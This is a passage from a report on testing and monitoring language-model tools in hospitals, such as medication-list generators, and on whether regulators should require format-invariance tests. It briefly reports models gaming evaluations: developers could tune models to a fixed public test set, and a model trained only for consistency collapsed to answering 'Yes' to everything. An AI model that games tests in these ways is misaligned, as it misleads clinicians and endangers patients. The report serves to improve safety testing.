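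In all three places, a later change by the vendor could undo the hospital's work. A new model version might read JSON correctly but misread the table, and the vendor would have no reason to test the table unless the hospital had supplied it. The UK commission recommends that contracts set out the risk controls each side agrees to. For this tool, the contract would need to cover who tests the table when the model changes.

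### Should the rules prescribe these tests?

One argument for requiring standard tests is that hospitals can't compare products without them. Vendors can now choose their own formats, patients and definition of a flip, so two products that both claim a 2% flip rate may differ greatly. TORTUS's developer similarly argues that manufacturers of self-certified devices monitor them in different ways, with no outside body checking, and so may be inconsistent in detecting when a product goes beyond its purpose. A legal minimum would help small hospitals most, because they are least able to design their own tests or demand results from a large vendor.

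There is public support for stricter rules in general. In the UK commission's call for evidence, 73% of the 761 respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents chose to take part, so they may not be typical, and the figure doesn't show whether they would want this particular test.

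The most obvious objection is the amount of work involved. Ruling out rare but dangerous changes in a tool's answers can take data from thousands of patients, and a clinician or pharmacist has to settle the doubtful cases. If every hospital had to repeat this for every tool and every update, some would skip updates, even ones that fixed faults, and others might give up useful software.

A detailed rule would also become outdated quickly. A regulator writing one in 2024 might have focused on models limited to 4,096 tokens and on formats that current models read easily. Developers would still have to run the tests it required, while newer problems went unexamined.

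If a regulator published a fixed set of test records in JSON, table and sentence form, developers could also tune their models to those records and pass the test without improving the product. The MHRA reports this concern about shared reference datasets for diagnostic tests, which can become outdated or lose their value if developers also use them to build their products.

These are strong objections to a rule that fixes the test cases and the pass mark, but they apply much less to a rule that fixes the method. A regulator could require developers to test a product on the forms of patient data it receives in real use, with patients whose data weren't used to develop it, and to repeat the test after any change to the model, prompt or serializer. Developers would have to publish the number of patients, the flip rate, the re-run variation and the severity of the changed answers. Such a rule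 wouldn't depend on a particular model or format. The vendor could test each version of its standard serializer once for all its customers, and only hospitals that wrote their own serializer would have to repeat the work.

Publishing results doesn't guarantee that anyone will use them, and the American agency's argument against model cards applies here too. Nobody has shown that hospitals with access to invariance results choose better products or make fewer errors. A trial would be a reasonable first step, and the Airlock has funding for three more years. If the trial went well, the rule would fit better in England's DCB standards than in device law, because the standards already cover summary tools that aren't devices and can apply to hospitals that write their own serializers.

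## What a hospital should do before and after going live

Since no rule expressly requires an invariance test, each hospital has to decide how to check a tool before launch and when to check it again. Studies support some of the steps below. The others are engineering judgments based on how the software works and has failed, and nobody has measured how many errors they prevent.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
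| Record the serializer, prompt and model version | Judgment, backed by faults that hospitals have found |
| Obtain the vendor's results by format | Judgment |
| Test on local records | Studies in which format effects varied between models |
| Run the tool silently | Common practice, with few studies of how best to do it |
| Set rules for refusal and human review | Studies of errors by models and clinicians; the thresholds are judgment |
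| Use one form with full names and units | Experiments on vital signs, but no hospital trial |
| Count and filter with code | Direct experiments |
| Ask in several forms, or train on them | Experiments on small models, mostly with exam-style questions |
| Retest after changes | Judgment, backed by known faults |

### Recording the version

A test result applies only to the combination of software that produced it, so the hospital should record the model version, the prompt, the serializer version, the data sources and date range, and the length at which the software cuts off a record. Saha and Edgcomb (2026), in *Practical Guide to Large Language Models for Information Extraction*, add the hardware, the settings that control randomness, and the degree of compression, which changed the flip rates in Alkaeed and colleagues' test.

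The hospital should ask for a dated version of the model, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, because the vendor can replace the model behind a name like "GPT-4o".

The software should also save the exact text it sends to the model for each answer. Without that text, nobody can tell later whether the serializer dropped a drug's status or the model ignored it. The saved text contains patient data and needs the same protection as the patient record. Duke logs every run of a saved prompt with its response and sources. According to Yeh and colleagues, this lets staff reassess a prompt after a model change and find the users a fault may have affected.

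### What to ask of the vendor

Before signing a contract, the hospital should ask for the vendor's test results for each input format it plans to use. These should include the number of patients, the flip rate, the re-run variation and the severity of the changed answers.

The contract can also require the vendor to give 60 days' notice before changing the model, prompt or serializer, to keep the old version available for some time afterward, and to warn the hospital quickly of faults found at other hospitals. In return, the hospital should tell the vendor before changing the data it sends.

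A vendor may be unable to promise all this because it often rents the model from another company, which decides when to retire it. The hospital should at least have the right to suspend the tool without penalty until it has tested the replacement model. Some vendors may refuse to disclose their prompt or serializer. The hospital can still enter invented patients into a test copy of the EHR and check the tool's answers, but it will have trouble finding the cause of any fault.

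### Local tests and silent trials

The hospital should then run invariance and directional tests on its own patients' records. The vendor's results can't replace these tests, because the best format for one model was often not the best for another, and each hospital has its own abbreviations and gaps in data. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) describes the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety as a major gap in knowledge about medical AI.

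A tool that passes can move to a silent trial, which *STEP* (2026) defines as running a frozen version of the tool on live patient data while clinicians can't see its output. This can reveal problems that the saved test cases lack, such as a drug that a nurse typed as free text or a new patient's half-empty record.

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, built a silent mode into its language-model tool, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). At rollout, Penda kept this mode on for clinicians in the comparison group, so it could see which alerts they would have received. An NHS evaluation of chest X-ray software, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, used results from silent running to choose settings and prepare a DCB0160 safety case.

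*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* covers 75 silent trials published between 2015 and 2025 and reports that no formal guidelines exist for running them. Most measured technical accuracy, and far fewer checked the outputs against what was clinically true at the site. For a medication list, that check would mean having a pharmacist confirm what the patient takes, because the record may be out of date.

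A silent trial doesn't test invariance by itself, since each patient's data normally reach the model in only one form. To test it, the team can also send a second, equivalent form for one patient in five. The team also needs a rule that if the hidden output reveals a real danger, such as a drug the ward has missed, the reviewer should tell the patient's clinicians, even though the trial is then no longer silent for that patient.

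A silent trial can't show how clinicians will use the output, because nobody sees it. The next step is a launch on one or two wards. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends deciding in advance which conditions would stop such a rollout.

### When the tool should refuse or ask for review

Models are poor at recognizing when they shouldn't answer. *Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) cites research in which leading models almost never declined when they should have. It also cites a randomized trial in which wrong suggestions from a language model lowered physicians' diagnostic accuracy by 14 percentage points, even though the physicians had received AI training. So ordinary code, rather than the model, should decide when to withhold an answer.

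For a medication list, the code could stop the request if a prescription has no status or a dose has no unit. It could also hold back any list it can't read or that doesn't match the active prescriptions, and send it to a pharmacist. If only one drug has a problem, showing the rest of the list with a clear warning may be more useful than showing nothing.

The tool should also refuse, or at least warn the user, when a record is too long to fit, because a model can answer less accurately with part of a document than with none. In one experiment, *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested MedGemma 4B on questions about research abstracts. The model answered 45.8% correctly with the full abstract and 34.5% with no abstract, but only 13.8% with one half removed. Removing the other half made almost no difference. The paper gives conflicting descriptions of which half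 was removed, so the result doesn't show which end of a text is safer to cut.

The timing of a check matters too. In May 2026, Duke's team found that one of Scout's search steps could fail after it had started returning evidence. Scout checked for evidence only once, after that step's turn had ended, so it could in principle have written an answer without supporting evidence. The team moved the check to just before the final answer, so that it runs even if an earlier step has failed. They also added two tests that run before every release.

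Staff have to prepare a list by hand each time a rule blocks one, so a rule that blocks 5% of 2,000 lists a month leaves them with 100 to prepare. The silent trial is a good time to measure how often this happens, because staff may start to ignore or bypass a rule that blocks too much.

### One standard form, with code for exact tasks

A hospital can reduce the variation by converting all structured data to one format, with full drug and test names, units, dates and statuses, before any model receives it. The evidence for this is indirect. Nguyen and colleagues' test with vital signs makes full names and units a sensible default, but it doesn't show that a single format makes a hospital safer.

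Standardizing has its own risk, because a fault in a shared serializer affects every tool that uses it. Converting free text is also riskier than converting coded fields. If a nurse types "half a tablet if dizzy", the serializer should pass on those words instead of forcing them into a dose field.

A hospital should use code for tasks that have an exact answer, such as filtering drugs by status, converting units or counting results above a threshold. Some models filtered the Mount Sinai tables almost perfectly by writing code, but for routine tasks a programmer can write the filter once instead of having a model write new code for each question. The hospital can then test the filter like any other software.

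Fixing the format of the output also helps. Poser, Klimas and colleagues (2026), in *Improving reliability and accuracy of structured data extraction*, had a small OpenAI model turn 30 neurology reports into spreadsheet rows. With a plain prompt, the model named 113 columns wrongly. A stricter instruction to follow the structure raised this to 147. With the vendor's built-in function for structured output, the model named no columns wrongly and left none out.

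### Asking in several forms

Another fix is to submit the same facts in several forms and compare the answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan tried a version of this on 1,000 medical exam questions. They gave MedGemma 4B the answer options in four different orders and took the most common answer, which was right 49.0% of the time, compared with an average of 45.1% for a single order. The benefit over normal use may be smaller, since the model scored 47.6% on the full set of 4,183 questions in their original order.

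Poser and colleagues compared answers from different models instead of answers to different forms of the input. They accepted an answer if at least two of three models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed on it. The error rate was 1.48%, compared with about 2% for neurologists, or roughly 8 errors against 11 in 540 answers, so the difference could easily be chance. They also excluded answers without a majority and had refined the prompt on the same 30 reports they used for the test, so the method would probably do worse on new reports.

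Voting works best when errors are independent. If each of three forms leads to a wrong answer 10% of the time, the chance that at least two are wrong is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

But if the model makes the same mistakes in every form, the error rate stays at 10%, and all three answers agree each time.

A model can give the same wrong answer repeatedly. Wang, Wang and Yang sampled eight answers to each question from Qwen3 8B. On MedQA, all eight agreed at the first attempt for 59% of the questions, and 13.4% of these unanimous answers were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. The eight samples used the same wording, so presenting the question in different forms might expose more of the errors, but it can't correct something the model has learned wrongly.

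Wang, Wang and Yang also tested whether searching for evidence against a unanimous answer would change it. Across their tests, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong answers changed, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of correct ones. The benefit is limited because most unanimous answers were correct. At those rates, the search would change 14 to 27 of the 100 wrong answers on MedQA, but also 21 to 36 of the 646 correct ones.

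*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that, in all six models tested, clinical questions answered more consistently tended to get less faithful explanations, meaning the stated reasons were less likely to be the real ones. Consistent answers therefore still call for caution, because they may come from a shortcut that works on most patients but not all.

For medication lists, a majority vote can do harm. If the model leaves out insulin when given two of the three forms, the vote removes insulin from the final list. It is safer to show a pharmacist any drug on which the model's answers differ. If the record no longer shows that spironolactone was stopped, the model will wrongly list it as active for every form, and comparing the answers will not reveal the error.

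The cost is usually manageable. Scout's model fees averaged $0.25 per task in the 30 days to 23 September 2026. At that price, running two extra forms of 2,000 lists a month would cost $1,000. Reviewing the disagreements could cost much more. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's test, the answers from the four orders agreed on only 70% of questions, and a hospital could hardly have staff check 30% of its lists. A stronger model on an easier task should give far more consistent answers, but the hospital needs to measure this before relying on the method.

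### Training on varied forms

Training can make a model less sensitive to question format. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote multiple-choice questions as true-or-false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions. After training on all four types, GLM4 9B answered 19.6% of the test questions correctly in every format, up from 12.1%. Part of this gain came from the model getting more questions right in at least one format. Among those questions, the share it got right in all four rose by about a third. Rewriting only 30% of the training questions often gave most of the benefit, while extra training on multiple-choice questions alone did little.

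In the closest medical example, *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, researchers adjusted a small part of MedGemma 4B using paraphrased questions about chest X-rays. The flip rate on 158 questions fell from 14.6% to 4.4%. Accuracy fell from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. On X-rays from another collection, the flip rate fell less, from 13.6% to 7.8%. When the researchers trained the model only to be consistent, it learned to answer "Yes" to everything. According to *PSF-Med*, the adjusted model was more accurate and more consistent than the much larger MedGemma 27B.

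*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on its own majority answer across differently worded prompts, without using correct answers. On 11 general language tasks, average agreement between prompts rose from 67% to 78% for Qwen 2.5 3B, and mean F1 rose by 9 points. But on a task about word meanings, where the model was already doing badly, the training made its wrong answers slightly more consistent, with agreement rising from 85% to 87% and F1 falling from 0.11 to 0.10.

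None of these experiments trained a model on the same patient record written as JSON, as a table and as sentences, so it is unknown whether such training would help with the text a hospital's serializer produces. Most hospitals can't retrain a commercial model themselves. If the vendor retrains it, the result is a new version that needs the full set of tests, including directional tests to catch a model that has become consistent by ignoring the facts.

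### Changes that require a retest

After launch, the hospital needs a list of events that trigger a new test. The one below is engineering judgment.

| Event | What could go wrong | Test before the change goes live |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | Different answers to the same text | Full test set on the old and new versions |
| EHR upgrade | A field changes its name or arrives empty | New extracts of test patients, compared field by field |
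| New laboratory codes or units | A result loses its name or gets the wrong unit | Every affected test, in the old and new forms |
| Prompt edit | A fix for one case harms others | Full test set |
| New site | Different abbreviations, codes and habits | A new sample of that site's patients |
| New language | Errors in negation, drug names or informal terms | A new sample, checked by clinicians who speak the language |

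Each change needs approval from someone other than the person who made it. This includes small edits, because a programmer who shortens "discontinued" to "DC" may not know that some clinicians use "DC" for "discharge". In an emergency, the hospital can switch the tool off immediately and test the repair before switching it back on.

Many changes will come without warning, so a hospital could run a few invented patients through the whole tool every morning, in addition to extracting test patients' records again from time to time, as Shah and colleagues do. If an invented patient's list had two drugs yesterday and has three today, an engineer should find out why before the wards start using the tool that day.

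### Monitoring, rollback and incident reports

Monitoring the model's input will usually give the quickest warning of a serializer fault. Software can track the share of prescriptions without a status, the share of laboratory results without a unit, the average number of drugs per patient and the share of records that are too long. If 1% of prescriptions normally lack a status and the figure jumps to 90% after an upgrade, the software can raise an alarm within the hour.

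Checking a sample of the answers is slower, but it can find faults that don't change the input. If 2% of lists contain a serious error, a pharmacist who checks 50 random lists a month has a 64% chance of seeing at least one in the first month (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) and a 95% chance within three months. Stanford also collects clinicians' corrections to its automated tasks and adds them to the test sets. These corrections are useful examples, but they can't be used to measure the error rate because clinicians miss some errors.

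There is little research on which of these methods works best. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, found little direct evidence on how organizations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

Rolling back a model or prompt to the last version that worked is simple if that version is still available. But if the EHR vendor has renamed a field, the old serializer can't read that field either, and the hospital will have to switch the tool off. Wards therefore need a way to work without the tool, and should practice this before launch. The hospital should also name a person on each shift who can switch the tool off without asking a committee.

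Switching the tool off doesn't help patients who have already received a faulty answer. Staff need to search the logs for every list made since the fault began, starting with patients on high-risk drugs, and tell the clinicians responsible.

A report button inside the tool makes errors easier to investigate, because the software can attach the input text, the output and the version numbers. Duke added one after its team found that sorting informal reports took too long as use grew. The hospital should also count errors that a clinician catches in time as incidents. It should send reports to the vendor, since other hospitals may have the same fault.

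### A plan for one medication-list tool

Suppose a hospital buys a tool that writes 2,000 medication lists a month from a table of prescriptions. Clinicians see each list before acting on it. The timings and numbers in this example are invented.

| Time | Work | Responsible | Condition for continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months 1–2 | Agree on notice of changes, access to logs and results by format | Purchasing lead and chief pharmacist | Signed contract that includes these terms |
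| Month 3 | Record all versions; build the input checks and the off switch | Integration engineer | A planted fault sets off the alarm |
| Month 4 | Test 300 patients' records in each form | Data analyst and pharmacist | Results within the limits set in advance |
| Month 5 | Run silently on all 2,000 lists | Engineer and pharmacist | No dangerous error without a known cause and a fix |
| Months 6–7 | Launch on two wards; a pharmacist checks every list | Ward consultant and pharmacist | No stopping condition met |
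| Month 8 | Launch on all wards; check 50 random lists a month | Clinical safety officer | – |

During the silent month, code compares every list with the active prescriptions and finds 90 that don't match. The pharmacist reads these and another 200 chosen at random. Most of the mismatches are for patients transferred from a nearby hospital, which sends their medication records as free text. The team decides that the tool won't write lists for these patients until the engineer has built and tested a way to handle those records. The 200 random lists contain no dangerous errors, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%, or 30 lists a month. After the full launch, the pharmacist therefore continues to check every list that contains insulin, warfarin or another high-risk drug.

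In month 14, the vendor gives 60 days' notice of a new model. The analyst runs both versions on the 300 test patients and every case from the incident reports. For the 300 test patients, the old model gets 282 lists right and the new one gets 288. The new model corrects 12 lists but makes errors in six that the old model got right.

Two of those six list methotrexate as a daily dose. Many arthritis patients take this drug once a week, and taking it daily by mistake can be fatal. The prescriptions give the day as free text ("Mondays"), and the hospital's code compares only drugs and doses, so it misses the error. The clinical safety officer refuses the update, even though the new model is more accurate on average.

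The engineer changes the serializer to write "ONCE A WEEK" next to the dose whenever a prescription names a single day, and the vendor agrees to keep the old model running for another month. The team then repeats the full test with the new serializer and adds 30 patients who take weekly drugs. All 30 lists are correct, but a sample this small can't rule out an error rate of almost 10%, so a pharmacist will check every list with a weekly drug. After running silently on live data for a week, the new model goes to the same two wards first. The old model stays available until the contract's deadline.

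### Matching the effort to the risk

Few tools need all of this. Duke requires more checks for prompts with more users. One clinician can use a saved prompt without further evidence if they check every answer. Sharing it with up to about five people requires success rates above 85% for accuracy, completeness and relevance on at least five patients. For up to 20 users, the team must evaluate at least 30 runs. Prompts for general use also get automated fact-checking and consistency checks. By August 2026, only two of the 752 saved prompts had completed approval for general use.

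Yeh and colleagues note that nobody has independently validated these thresholds, and the lower ones are weak. With five patients, a success rate above 85% requires success on all five. A prompt that works for only 70% of patients would pass 17% of the time (0.7⁵).

When judging risk, a hospital should also consider how serious an error could be and whether anyone will check the answer before it affects the patient, not only how many people use the tool. A prompt that one doctor uses to calculate insulin doses could do more harm than one that a thousand people use to find appointment dates. A tool that finds appointment dates may need only 30 test cases and a report button. A medication list that a clinician reviews justifies the plan above. If a tool sorts patients' messages or answers patients directly, the hospital should do more, including regular checks of the messages the tool marked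 as routine.

### Hospitals without the staff or data

Duke and Stanford have their own software engineers and data scientists. A hospital with 50 beds may have one person who manages the EHR, and may need years to see 300 patients with complex drug lists. Such a hospital can't follow the full plan, and asking it to might only lead it to skip testing.

Hospitals could share a test set of invented patients, with correct answers that pharmacists have agreed on. It could include rare but dangerous cases that a small hospital hardly ever sees, such as weekly methotrexate. But it wouldn't contain each hospital's own abbreviations or missing fields. Vendors might also train their models on it, so the organizers would need to keep some cases secret and replace them regularly.

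A hospital can also use its contract to shift work to the vendor, provided it accepts the vendor's standard serializer instead of writing its own. A large vendor has little reason to change its terms for one small customer, so hospitals may need to negotiate as a group. Because the vendor also benefits from good results, someone else should be able to repeat its tests.

A regional assurance service could employ the engineers and pharmacists that each hospital lacks. It could also combine test results. If ten hospitals use the same model, prompt and serializer, and each tests 30 patients without finding a changed answer, the upper limit on the flip rate falls from 9.5% for one hospital to 1% for the group. This works only if their patients and data are similar, and a bad interface at one hospital could still go unnoticed in the average. The service would need funding and access to patient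 data, and a mistake in its method would affect every member. Hospitals would also have to tell it when a laboratory starts reporting results in a new unit.

Whichever of these options a hospital chooses, it still has to do some work itself. Even a small hospital can run the records of 30 of its own patients through the tool, have a pharmacist read the resulting medication lists, and repeat this after each change. It also needs someone who can switch the tool off. If it can't do this, it shouldn't use a language model for medication lists, and could use ordinary code to display the active prescriptions instead.
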